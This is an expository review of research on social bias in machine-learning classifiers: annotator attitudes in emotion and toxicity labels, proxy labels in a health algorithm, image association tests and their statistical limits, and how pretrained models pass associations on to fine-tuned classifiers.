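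To find the source, the researchers removed the 459 training texts that mentioned these politicians, less than 6% of the total, and retrained the model. The table gives the share of the variation in scores that party and gender together explain. The p-value is the proportion of 100,000 random reshufflings that fitted at least as well as the original data.

| Input | Original model | Retrained without the texts |
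|---|---|---|
| names alone | 66.5% (p = 0.008) | 42.1% (p = 0.076) |
| names in neutral sentences | 52.0% (p = 0.049) | 22.4% (p = 0.101) |
| names in political sentences | 66.2% (p = 0.018) | 10.4% (p = 0.202) |

None of the retrained model's results is significant at the 5% level. For names alone, Koalicja Obywatelska's advantage fell from 5.8 points to 1.6, so the original model seems to have learned much of it from those few hundred texts.

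However, the analysis covers only 22 politicians, because the training texts never mentioned the other two. It fits five parameters besides the overall level, four for party and one for gender, and would explain about 24% of the variation on average even if the scores were random. The retrained model's results for sentences are therefore no better than chance. After a standard correction for the number of parameters, the analysis explains 55% of the variation for names alone before the removal and 24% after it.

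The original result also depends partly on gender, and only two of the politicians were women. Party alone explains 48.5% of the variation in scores for names, with a p-value of 0.051. Party probably does affect the scores, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Plisiecki and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the annotators rated texts about politicians in line with their own political views. As support, they cite an earlier study by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer in which annotators were more likely to read a sentence as supporting immigration if they thought it came from a left-wing party. Peters (2022) argues in *Algorithmic Political Bias in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that social norms against political bias are weaker than those against racial or gender bias, which may make raters less careful to avoid it.

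But removing the texts doesn't separate the annotators' attitudes from those of the people who wrote the texts. If posts about the ruling coalition were harsher than posts about the opposition, a model could learn a shortcut that links the coalition's politicians with negative language, even from impartial ratings. The researchers tried to rule this out by controlling for the average rating of the texts that mentioned each politician. On its own, this average explained only 17.5% of the variation, and the result for party and gender remained significant when they included it. This is some evidence against a shortcut. However, the average comes from the annotators' own ratings, so it mixes the tone of the texts with the attitudes it is supposed to exclude. A better test would be to have people rate the same texts with the names hidden.

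The evidence about the annotators' politics is also weak. In their preprint, Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024) report that 15 of the 20 annotators answered a questionnaire sent five months after the ratings. All 15 agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they choose. On whether the government should reduce income differences, five agreed, five disagreed and five were neutral. For names alone, the model scored politicians from Konfederacja, the most conservative party, 6.2 points above the ruling coalition's and the left's only 3.0 points above, although such a group might be expected to favour the left over Konfederacja. The researchers suggest that the annotators may have disliked the government more than they disliked conservatism. In the journal version, they move the questionnaire to an appendix and call its evidence tentative.

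Some of what remained after retraining may come from mentions that the researchers could not remove. The politician mentioned most often was Jarosław Kaczyński, and the training data also contained texts about his twin brother Lech, a former president from the same party. The researchers acknowledge that the pretrained language model is another possible source. It may have linked politicians with praise or scandal before it was trained on any emotion ratings. Chance could also account for much of the remainder. Fine-tuning the same base model on ratings of non-political texts, and then scoring the names, would help show how much came from pretraining.

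A follow-up study, *Reducing social biases in text-based emotion prediction using semantic blinding* (Plisiecki, 2026), used the same ratings and politicians but a network that receives only each word's estimated emotional value and its grammatical role, not the word itself. Party and gender explained between 8% and 14% of the variation in the network's scores, less than expected by chance. Its scores also correlated less strongly with the annotators' valence ratings, at 0.72 compared with 0.88 for the ordinary model. An earlier version, *Eradicating Social Biases in Sentiment Analysis* (Plisiecki, 2024), explains that a model that cannot identify a politician cannot connect the name with the raters' bias, so the bias looks like random noise.

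This supports the idea that the original effect depended on recognising names, but it can't show whether the raters or the writers were responsible. The new model's scores for names also varied twice as much within parties, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. No one seems to have independently replicated either study.

The attitude found in the Polish model is quite narrow. The model gives lower scores to one governing coalition and perhaps higher scores to women, though the second pattern is little more than a guess because it rests on only two women. Plisiecki and colleagues suspect that attitudes to abstract ideas such as democracy or anarchism could enter a model in the same way, but they did not test this.

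### Dialect and toxicity labels

Research on toxic language provides stronger evidence that raters' attitudes affect labels. Much of it concerns African American English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules, in which "she at the library" is a regular way to say "she is at the library". *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, summarises the early results. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that features of the dialect correlated with toxicity labels in widely used collections of tweets. Models trained on these collections were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. In the same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found a similar racial bias in all five.

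Two further findings suggest that raters' attitudes affect the labels, so a correlation between dialect and label may not come only from the collections having more offensive tweets in one dialect. In the 2019 study, Sap and colleagues told some raters which dialect a tweet was probably written in. These raters were less likely than others to call the same tweets in African American English offensive. In 2022, Sap and colleagues found that raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A model trained on such ratings would learn to be too strict with Black writers and to miss some of the attacks on them.

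Toxicity classifiers can also learn shortcuts that are easily confused with the effects of raters' attitudes. If most of the training comments that mention Muslims or gay people are abusive, a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of abuse, even if every label is right. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) found that 85% of the sentences with neutral terms for marginalised groups in the HateXplain dataset were labelled as hate speech. Adding harmless comments that mention these groups would weaken the link between the terms and abuse, but it would not change how raters judge a dialect.

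Hartmann and colleagues also tested five commercial moderation services by swapping terms for dominant groups with terms for marginalised ones. Terms for most marginalised groups received higher hate speech scores. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people received higher scores in every service and sample, while terms for Latino people often received slightly lower scores than their "white" counterparts. The services' training data are not public, so it is unclear whether the differences come from the choice of texts or from the raters.

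Dialect bias persists in widely available classifiers. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, a popular toxicity model, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in Standard American English. The African American English tweets had an average toxicity score of 0.28, against 0.15 for the others, and an average "identity hate" score of 0.046, against 0.005. Ghimire suggests that the model learned to associate unusual language with toxicity because the dialect was rare in its training data, which would be a different cause from biased labels. The test cannot separate the two causes, or exclude real differences in content, because it did not match the tweets by meaning and assumed that all of them were harmless. It also relied on another model to identify each tweet's dialect.

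A classifier may do better if it learns to recognise African American English. In *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024) trained a network to detect this dialect as well as offensive and otherwise biased posts, hoping that it would then be less likely to mistake the dialect for offensive language. Learning to detect the dialect reduced the differences in performance between texts in the dialect and other texts, which suggests that some of the problem lies in how models process it. But the researchers measured performance against the existing human labels, so a classifier could do equally well on both kinds of text and still reproduce the raters' prejudices.

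### Whose judgement becomes the label

If a model learns what its raters would say, different raters should produce a different model. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected toxicity ratings for 6,822 posts about eight social groups. Half the ratings for each post came from members of the group and half from other people. The two sets of raters disagreed on whether a post was toxic in 27.5% of cases. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ones to posts about Asian people. Existing moderation systems matched the group members' labels only 63.6% of the time on average.

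Some of the disagreement is unrelated to group membership. Agreement among raters was only moderate, so two panels of three people from the same group would also disagree on many posts. The original posts were machine-generated, and most had a machine-generated conversation around them, so the figures may not apply to real discussions.

Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, used real comments to study how the choice of raters affects moderation. They had 16,221 Americans' decisions about whether to remove comments, drawn from a set of 102,463 on Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. When women and men judged the same comments, women wanted to remove 33% and men 30%. The researchers then simulated moderation by teams of 20 and calculated how much the teams would reduce the toxicity each group perceived. As the proportion of men on a team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction in toxicity perceived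 by women fell from 22.5% to 12%.

Black participants wanted to remove more comments than white participants did, but they benefited least from moderation by each of the four more realistic teams, with reductions of 10.6% to 13.5%. Even a team that matched the US population did not protect them equally. Chen and Lee did not train a classifier, but one that predicted such a team's decisions perfectly would reproduce the same inequality, and measuring its accuracy would not reveal it.

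Demographic groups are only a rough guide to attitudes, though. *Who and What?* (2026) reports that only two rater characteristics consistently predicted toxicity ratings across different parts of the data: how acceptable the rater found the particular post and how strongly they wanted it removed. Both are almost the same judgement as toxicity, so they explain little about where the ratings come from, but the finding does suggest that balancing a panel by race and gender may leave important differences in attitude.

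Developers increasingly use language models to label data, which changes the source of the bias without removing it. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared such labels with human ratings of 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that the human raters considered harmless, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. All seven language models in the study flagged comments containing "you" too often. A narrow classifier trained on these labels would probably learn that addressing someone directly is toxic. Attitudes to social groups, which this example doesn't involve, could enter a classifier in the same way.

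Checking how well a language model agrees with human raters may not reveal the problem. In one comparison, Haiku agreed with people somewhat better than Gemma, a Google model. But Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising as replies went deeper into a conversation, while Gemma's correctly showed it falling. Labeling mistakes can reverse a pattern when they depend on the type of comment, whereas random mistakes only make it harder to see.

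Labels from language models can also be political. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) compared how human experts and GPT and Llama models judged whether news articles leaned left or right. In both groups, an article's sentiment about Democratic politicians moved the judgement to the left, and its sentiment about Republicans moved it to the right. The paper attributes this to people's prior beliefs and the models' training.

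The dialect research shows a broader attitude than the Polish audit, since it affects how a classifier treats the everyday language of a large social group. But it is still a single association, between a way of writing and offensiveness. None of these studies shows that a toxicity classifier also associates African American English with particular jobs or with crime.

### When the label stands in for something else

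A label can introduce a social inequality even if it doesn't record anyone's opinion. Developers often use a proxy label, something easy to measure that stands in for what they want to know. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined the best-known example, a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. The algorithm did not use race as an input. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the developer had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost.

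Costs depend on how ill people are, but also on how much treatment they get. Among 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at one large teaching hospital, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The algorithm therefore gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8.

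The researchers simulated a fairer selection by giving the places of healthier white patients to sicker Black patients until the Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the proportion of Black patients in the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm predicted costs reasonably well. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so a test against actual costs would have found little wrong. More cost data would not have helped, but changing the label did. When the researchers trained their own models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the label was total cost and 26.7% if it was the number of chronic illnesses. They also worked with the developer to test a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the difference in illness between Black and white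 patients with the same score by 84%.

This is the widest social pattern of the three cases, because costs reflect many differences in how patients get care and how doctors treat them. But it entered the training data as a single number. The algorithm need not have learned anything about race to reproduce a large racial inequality, because it could predict low costs just from a patient having had little treatment in the past.

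## Do narrow classifiers hold the broad stereotypes found in general-purpose models?

The raters' attitudes and the unequal costs each affected one kind of judgement, whereas general-purpose models contain a much wider range of social associations. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier finding that a CLIP model placed pictures representing homosexuality close to words such as "offending" and "vulgar", and those representing heterosexuality close to "blissful" and "awesome". *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reviews studies of CLIP models that report associations involving gender, race, age, occupation and religion. Nearly all of these studies attribute the associations to stereotyped material in the models' web training data, though several note that the results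 depend heavily on the choice of text prompts and labels.

CLIP turns both pictures and words into representations and measures how close they are, so researchers can test how strongly it associates a picture with almost any description. They can't test a classifier this way if it returns only a cooking score, but they can still use a family of methods called association tests, which require only the classifier's representations.

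### How an association test works

One way to test models for stereotypes is adapted from psychology's Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words or pictures as quickly as they can. Someone who links flowers with pleasantness pairs pleasant words with flowers faster than with insects. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) replaced reaction times with the closeness of word vectors. Vectors computed from ordinary web text reproduced a range of human biases, including harmless ones about flowers and insects and others about race and gender. *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (Steed and Caliskan, 2020) adapted the word-vector test to images.

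The test needs four sets of pictures. X and Y show the two groups or things to compare, such as men and women, and A and B show two concepts, such as careers and family life. The researcher passes all the pictures through the network and records their representations. For any picture w in X or Y, the test calculates how much closer w is to A than to B:

s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B.

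The cosine, cos, measures how similar the directions of two representations are. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The differential association is the total for the first group minus the total for the second:

s(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over X − sum of s(y, A, B) over Y.

Suppose that there are two pictures of men and two of women, with these invented values:

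| Picture | Average closeness to career pictures | Average closeness to family pictures | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| first man | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| second man | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| first woman | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| second woman | 0.32 | 0.34 | −0.02 |

The differential association is (0.10 + 0.06) − (0.02 − 0.02), or 0.16. A permutation test estimates how easily chance could produce such a value. It divides the same pictures into two groups in every possible way (or in 10,000 random ways if there are too many), regardless of who is in them, and recalculates the value each time. The p-value is the share of divisions that give a value at least as large as the original. Four pictures can form two pairs in six ways, and only the original division gives 0.16 or more, so p is 1/6, or about 0.17.

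The effect size, d, is the difference between the two groups' average values of s, divided by the standard deviation of s over all pictures. Here, d is (0.08 − 0) / 0.045, or about 1.8.

The example shows why both numbers matter. For two groups of equal size, d cannot exceed 2, so 1.8 is very large, but the result is far from statistically significant because there are so few pictures. The effect size also doesn't measure how large the differences are, since d would still be 1.8 if every s were ten times smaller. A high d means that the two groups' values of s overlap little, but the gap between them may be too small to affect any of the network's outputs.

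The test also measures only the difference between the two groups. In the example, the women are on average equally close to careers and family, so the whole score comes from the men, but d would be the same if the men were neutral and the women leaned towards family. The p-value counts only differences in the expected direction, so a strong link in the opposite direction produces a p-value near 1, and researchers who count significant results will miss it.

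*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) criticises the word version for its short word lists and notes that many studies include no neutral words for comparison. The picture version has similar weaknesses, and some of its sets contain only three pictures. If X and Y each had three, the six pictures could be split equally between them in only 20 ways, so p could never fall below 0.05.

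### One label-trained network among twelve trained on ImageNet

Steed and Caliskan reproduced eight human biases, including ones about race and gender, in SimCLR and iGPT, two self-supervised models trained on ImageNet's photographs without its labels. The results therefore don't show whether a network trained to predict labels would have the same associations.

*A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning* (Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo, 2022) reports 39 tests on 13 versions of ResNet-50, a standard image network. One version was trained on ImageNet's labels, eleven were trained on the same photographs by self-supervision, and one had random weights. The label-trained version is strictly a single-task classifier, although sorting photographs into a thousand categories is a far broader task than recognising cooking.

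Some of the self-supervised networks learned by solving geometric puzzles, such as working out how far a photograph had been rotated. Others sorted photographs into clusters and then learned to predict the cluster. Contrastive networks learned to give similar representations to altered copies of the same photograph, and most also learned to give different photographs dissimilar representations.

Sirotkin and colleagues counted a "bias" whenever a test's p-value fell below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.01, the final layers of the contrastive networks had 8 to 12 biases each. The label-trained network had 8, one of the clustering networks had 2, and the network trained on rotations had none. The researchers conclude that contrastive training produces more biases than the other self-supervised methods, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.049). One geometric network, which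 learned to predict where one patch of a photograph lay relative to another, had as many biases as any contrastive network.

The label-trained network had about eleven biases in the first of the six layers tested, four in the second and eight in the last. Most of those in the first layer linked pleasantness with white, light-skinned or thin people, but none of those in the last layer did.

Six of the eight associations in the last layer are versions of a single one, between men and careers or women and family, tested with different combinations of white and Black men and women. Of the other two, one is the harmless link between flowers and pleasantness, and one compares white men with Black women on science. Another six tests had p-values of 0.99, which means strong links in the opposite direction to the one tested. These included both tests of whether Black people were more closely associated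 with weapons than white people were.

### What an untrained network scores

The network with random weights complicates all these counts because it had about ten biases in its last layer, more than the label-trained network and as many as a typical contrastive one. This network was never trained, so it cannot have learned a stereotype. Its scores must come from the test pictures and how it processes them.

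Sirotkin and colleagues suspected that simple visual similarities explain the association between light skin and pleasantness. The pictures chosen to represent pleasantness tend to be bright, and those chosen for unpleasantness tend to be dark. Pictures of light skin are also brighter than pictures of dark skin. A network that preserves information about brightness will therefore place light-skinned people nearer to the pleasant pictures, whatever those pictures show.

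To test this, the researchers remeasured 13 social biases they had found in the untrained network after randomly shuffling the pixels in the pictures of the groups or objects being compared. Shuffling destroys every shape and texture but keeps each picture's overall mix of colours. Eleven of the 13 biases remained. The effect size for the association between thin people and pleasantness hardly changed, from 1.88 to 1.80, and for a test comparing Abraham Lincoln and Donald Trump it rose from 0.98 to 1.40.

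The gender and career test was an exception. Its effect size fell from 0.62 to −0.16 after shuffling. The untrained network must have been responding to something in the layout of the images that shuffling removes, perhaps their textures or the position of light and dark areas.

Sirotkin and colleagues report the counts without the natural correction of subtracting the untrained network's scores, but their detailed results allow a comparison. The table gives effect sizes for six of the 39 tests, where positive numbers indicate the stereotyped direction.

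| Test | Untrained, last layer | Label-trained, first layer | Label-trained, last layer | SimCLR (contrastive), last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flowers and pleasantness | −0.54 | −0.80 | 1.73 | 1.69 |
| thin people and pleasantness | 1.88 | 1.82 | 0.22 | −0.31 |
| light skin and pleasantness | 1.40 | 1.51 | −0.73 | 0.22 |
| white people and pleasantness | 0.95 | 1.27 | −0.49 | 0.45 |
| men and careers, first set of pictures | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
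| men and careers, second set of pictures | 0.31 | 0.52 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

The first layer of the label-trained network gives much the same results as the untrained network, as expected if both mainly preserve brightness and colour. By the last layer, the links between pleasantness and thin, light-skinned or white people have shrunk or reversed, and a strong link between flowers and pleasantness has appeared. The flower link suggests that the test can detect something about what the pictures show once a network has learned to recognise objects.

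For race and pleasantness, the comparison with the untrained network casts doubt even on the results for contrastive networks. The five that Sirotkin and colleagues classed as purely contrastive had effect sizes between 0.45 and 0.83, all significant at the 5% level but lower than the untrained network's 0.95. Training may have given these networks a real association while removing an artificial one, but the scores are equally compatible with training that only weakened what the random weights had preserved.

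The best evidence that the label-trained network learned an association comes from the tests on gender and careers. In all six that were significant, the effect size was 0.07 to 1.21 higher than in the untrained network. The ImageNet labels cover many objects that tend to appear with men or women or in particular settings, such as suits, aprons and cribs, so learning to recognise these objects might lead the network to represent pictures of men as more similar to pictures of offices. However, the six tests reuse many of the same pictures, and the study included only one label-trained network, so another training run with different random starting weights might give a different result.

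It is also unclear whether such associations affect decisions. Sirotkin and colleagues fitted new final layers to SimCLR, which had a gender and career score of 0.71, and to a clustering network with a score of 0.37, to classify the people in a photograph as friends, relatives, a couple or colleagues. Among photographs of colleagues, SimCLR was correct more often than the clustering network when all were men (82.5% compared with 74.6%) and less often when all were women (72.7% compared with 81.8%). The researchers take this as a sign that the association carried over to the new task. But the percentages imply only 22 photographs of female colleagues, so the difference for women is only two photographs.

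### Opposite associations from the same photographs

Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt (2023), in *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers*, found that networks trained on the same photographs can have opposite social associations. They ran 15 association tests on six vision transformers, a type of network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. Five of the six had learned from ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. The result suggests that networks don't simply absorb the social patterns in their training photographs.

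On the test that compares European and African Americans on pleasantness, the effect size was 1.28 for a model called BEiT and −0.81 for another called MAE. On the equivalent test for European and Native Americans, it was 0.84 for DINO and −1.15 for MAE. (The paper's own example, MAE and MoCo on the Native American test, is a poor one. Both effect sizes are negative, and MoCo was the model that had learned from the smaller ImageNet.)

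Changing only the size of a model can reverse the result. In the test comparing European and African Americans, the small iGPT scored 0.54, the medium one −0.47 and the large one −0.77. Brinkmann and colleagues describe the direction of the effects as somewhat consistent across sizes, which is much truer of MAE than of iGPT. They also found smaller average effects in larger models.

Four associations had the same direction in all six models. Women were closer to family than men were, and Arab-Muslims were closer to unpleasantness than other people were. Thin people were closer to pleasantness than fat people were, and Christianity was closer to pleasantness than Judaism was. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that these associations come from the training data. But we would also expect the models to agree if the scores came from the test pictures, which were the same for every model. Three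 of the four associations also appeared in Sirotkin and colleagues' untrained network. In the last layer, the test for thin people reached 1.88 and the gender and career test reached 0.62, while the Arab-Muslim test reached 0.95 in the first layer. An untrained vision transformer might score differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

In a further experiment, Brinkmann and colleagues used an image generator to make 159,393 altered copies of ImageNet photographs, swapping men for women and women for men. They then trained two models, MoCo and MAE, from scratch with and without the copies. With the copies, the gender and career score fell from 1.25 to 1.04 in MoCo but rose from 0.50 to 0.55 in MAE. The copies made up only about 11% of the enlarged collection, so a large change was perhaps unlikely. Still, the rise in MAE is hard to explain if the score mainly reflects how often men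 and women appear with particular objects.

In the study's best-known result, Brinkmann and colleagues report that models trained with "discriminative" objectives have fewer biases than those trained with "generative" ones. Here, a discriminative model learns to give similar representations to different views of the same picture, as contrastive networks do, and a generative model learns to reconstruct missing parts of pictures. All six models were self-supervised, and none had learned to predict a human label. The result therefore does not show that ordinary classifiers, which are also often called discriminative, hold fewer stereotypes.

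### Training data in 131 CLIP models

Ghate and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about how much training data matters. They ran 26 association tests on 131 CLIP models, which differed in size, architecture and training data, and obtained 3,406 effect sizes. Some tests used only pictures, some only text, and some compared the two. To make the results more reliable, they represented pleasantness with pictures and words that people had rated.

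In 79% of cases, the association pointed in the same direction as in people. The strongest associations linked flowers and musical instruments to pleasantness, with average effect sizes above 1. Associations with social groups were weaker and varied more. Some depended on the type of input. For example, pleasantness was more closely associated with younger people in the text tests but with older people in the picture tests.

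The researchers used a regression to estimate how each feature of a model affected its scores. The choice of training data was the strongest predictor. Models trained on DFN, a collection filtered by a neural network, had effect sizes 0.61 higher on average than models trained on a collection called CC12M. For models trained on several other large web collections, the difference was 0.31 to 0.40. Architecture, the number of weights and the amount of training data had no significant effect.

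CC12M's creators replaced people's names in the captions with a generic word for a person. Ghate and colleagues suspect that this left less material from which a model could learn associations with social groups, but they did not test it.

The two studies are compatible because they varied different factors, the training method and the training data, and both can matter. Brinkmann and colleagues compared models mostly trained on the same photographs but with different methods. Ghate and colleagues compared models trained in much the same way, by matching pictures with captions, but on different collections.

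The CLIP study also avoids part of the problem with untrained networks, because every model received the same test pictures and words. Picture brightness alone therefore can't explain why some training collections led to higher scores than others. Comparing the models gives better evidence of the training data's influence than any single model's score.

But a higher score isn't always a sign of more prejudice. Models that linked flowers or instruments more strongly with pleasantness also tended to do better on 35 other tasks, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.82. A model that handles pictures and words well will probably encode many widespread associations, harmless or not. The correlation between racial associations and task performance was significant only in the picture tests, at 0.35.

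These results give a reason to expect fewer social associations in a narrow classifier, because its training data contain much less social information. CLIP learns from hundreds of millions of captions that may name groups, praise people or insult them, whereas a cooking classifier receives only photographs labelled yes or no. The CLIP study didn't include a narrow classifier, so this is an extrapolation from differences among very broad collections.

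### A chest X-ray classifier and a foundation model

In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) directly compared a narrow model, the disease classifier from their earlier study, with a broader one, a foundation model for chest X-rays. The foundation model turns an X-ray into a representation, which developers can use to train their own small classifier.

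The researchers passed the same X-rays from CheXpert through both models. They resampled the patients as in the earlier study, found the directions along which each model's representations varied most, and tested whether women and men, or pairs of racial groups, were distributed differently along them.

The first three directions mainly separated healthy from diseased patients. Groups differed significantly along these directions in 10 of 12 comparisons in the foundation model, compared with 4 of 12 in the disease classifier. The contrast was clearest for sex, with women and men differing along all of the first four directions in the foundation model and none in the disease classifier. The first three directions also accounted for over 53% of the total variation in the disease classifier but only 37% in the foundation model, which suggests that the foundation model's representations contain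 more information unrelated to disease.

Glocker and colleagues next trained three disease classifiers on the foundation model's representations. All three were less accurate than the original classifier, and their performance differed more between groups. The researchers scored each classifier by its rate of correct detections minus its rate of false alarms. Compared with the average across groups, the three classifiers scored about 7% to 8% lower for women when recognising X-rays without any finding, and about 11% to 12% lower for Black patients when detecting fluid around the lungs.

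This fits the expectation that a narrower model contains less information about social groups, but it is weak evidence that narrow training is the reason, because the two models differed in several other ways. The disease classifier was trained on CheXpert, the collection used for the test. The foundation model was trained on more than 800,000 other X-rays, over 700,000 of them from India. Its owners did not release its weights, so Glocker and colleagues could train only new layers on top, whereas training on CheXpert had adjusted every layer of the disease classifier.

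The foundation model was also less general than the term "foundation model" suggests, because it had learned to separate normal from abnormal X-rays using labels extracted from radiologists' reports. Both models learned first from everyday photographs and then from diagnostic labels, so the study doesn't compare a label-trained model with a self-supervised one.

Looking only at the main directions also understates what a representation contains, since the earlier study had shown that race could be read from the same disease classifier. Even the foundation model's stronger differences are not stereotypes, because they show only that its representations vary with sex and race, not that it associates either with anything outside medicine.

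### The shortage of tests on narrow classifiers

The label-trained ResNet-50 in Sirotkin and colleagues' study is the closest thing to a direct test of whether a single-task classifier holds broad stereotypes. *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (Krug and Stober, 2025) used linear probes and maps of network activity to study how widely used ImageNet classifiers represent faces. The classifiers' representations distinguished ages most clearly. They also distinguished some ethnicities, and women from men in middle-aged groups, but less clearly.

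These results show what the classifiers encode, but not whether they associate older people more closely with illness, wisdom or other concepts. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run association tests on a network trained from scratch to predict one narrow label, such as whether a photograph shows cooking.

The standard tests would make little sense for some classifiers. A network trained only on chest X-rays has never processed a photograph of an office or a family dinner. It would still produce representations of such photographs, but the distances between them would depend on accidental similarities in brightness and edges. Researchers would have to test concepts that can appear in an X-ray, which excludes most social stereotypes.

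A cooking classifier is easier to test because it takes ordinary photographs of people and places. A researcher could measure whether it represents hospital wards as more similar to women than to men, then run the same photographs through untrained copies of the network. Only a clearly stronger association in the trained classifier would suggest that learning to recognise cooking had created or strengthened it.

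## What does a classifier inherit when it is built on a general-purpose model?

A classifier built on a pretrained model may keep social associations that the model learned during pretraining. Researchers call this "bias transfer." Their results appear contradictory, largely because they retrained different parts of the model on very different kinds of new data.

### What happens to the old weights

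If a developer freezes the pretrained encoder, training adjusts only the new final layer, which starts with random weights. Full fine-tuning adjusts every layer.

Either way, the new layer starts with no link between gender and the label. But the encoder may have mixed gender into the features that the layer uses. Suppose someone trained a network to tell old faces from young ones on pictures in which most of the old people were men. Its encoder reduces each face to one number, z, which is 1 for an old woman, −1 for a young woman, and 0.5 higher for a man of the same age. A second developer freezes this encoder and trains a new layer on pictures of women only, half of them old. The result is p = σ(2z), where p is the estimated probability that a face is old. An old woman scores 0.88 and a young woman 0.12. An old man would score 0.95 and a young man 0.27, although the second data set contained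 no men.

Adding men to that data set would not help. The new layer receives only z, so any version that gives older people higher scores will also give men higher scores than women of the same age. Real encoders produce hundreds of numbers, and a new layer can often learn a combination in which gender cancels out, but only if its training data includes both men and women.

Full fine-tuning can change the encoder itself, but there is no training signal to correct a feature that never affects the loss on the new examples. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) shows this for a linear classifier that starts from its old weights w. For an example x with label y, the gradient of the loss is (σ(w·x) − y)·x, so each training step adds some multiple of x to the weights. If a direction v is at right angles to every new example, then v·x = 0 and no step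 can change w·v. If the old classifier relied on v, the new one will too, unless the training method also shrinks all weights. Such directions always exist when there are fewer new examples than numbers in each input.

Deep networks are not linear, and a step that improves one feature can disturb others. But the argument still explains why training on a small or uniform data set may leave much of the general-purpose model unchanged.

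### Associations planted in the source data

Salman and colleagues tested whether classifiers inherit associations from pretraining by adding a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet. They pretrained networks on the altered collection and adapted them to other image collections without the square. Then they added the square to test pictures and counted how many correct answers became wrong. When the encoder was frozen, the square caused more errors than it did in classifiers built on the unaltered ImageNet, whichever new collection they used. The effect was smaller with full fine-tuning, and several other types of network were more resistant than the ResNet-18 used in the main experiments.

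Salman and colleagues also added the square at random to images across all classes of the new data, so that it no longer helped predict the label. This removed the planted association when all layers could change, but did not fully remove it when the encoder was frozen.

They found a similar pattern with a social trait. From CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, they selected 4,000 old men, 1,000 old women, 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women, and trained a network to tell old from young. They then adapted it to a set of women's faces, half of them old. The new classifier was still more likely to call men old and women young, with a frozen encoder as well as with full fine-tuning. With a frozen encoder, adding men who were equally often old and young did not remove the link either. (The main text describes this last data set as half men, but an appendix describes it as 80% women, which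 would be a weaker correction.)

The source models in the CelebA experiment were narrow classifiers trained on deliberately skewed data. The experiment shows that a new classifier can inherit a gender association, but it gives little evidence of how much a typical general-purpose model passes on. Salman and colleagues also found that classifiers inherited associations from the ordinary ImageNet dataset, though with shapes rather than people. Laying a chain-link pattern or a yellow circle over pictures strongly skewed the answers of classifiers built on an ImageNet network, but not those of classifiers trained from random weights on the same new data.

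### Gender associations before and after fine-tuning

*Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (Ranjit, Ray and colleagues, 2023) ran association tests on six unmodified pretrained networks before and after fine-tuning each one to label objects in photographs. The table gives the results for Open Images, a collection of over nine million photographs. Positive scores mean that men were more closely associated with cars or surfboards, and women with fashion items.

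| Network | Pretraining | Cars, before | Cars, after | Surfboards, before | Surfboards, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | ImageNet with labels | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.14 | −0.13 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet with labels | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.09 | −0.25 |
| SimCLR | ImageNet without labels | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.15 | −0.27 |
| MoCo | ImageNet without labels | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.44 | −0.12 |
| BiT-M | larger ImageNet with labels | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.04 |
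| CLIP | 400 million web pictures with text | 0.96 | 0.76 | 1.03 | 0.58 |

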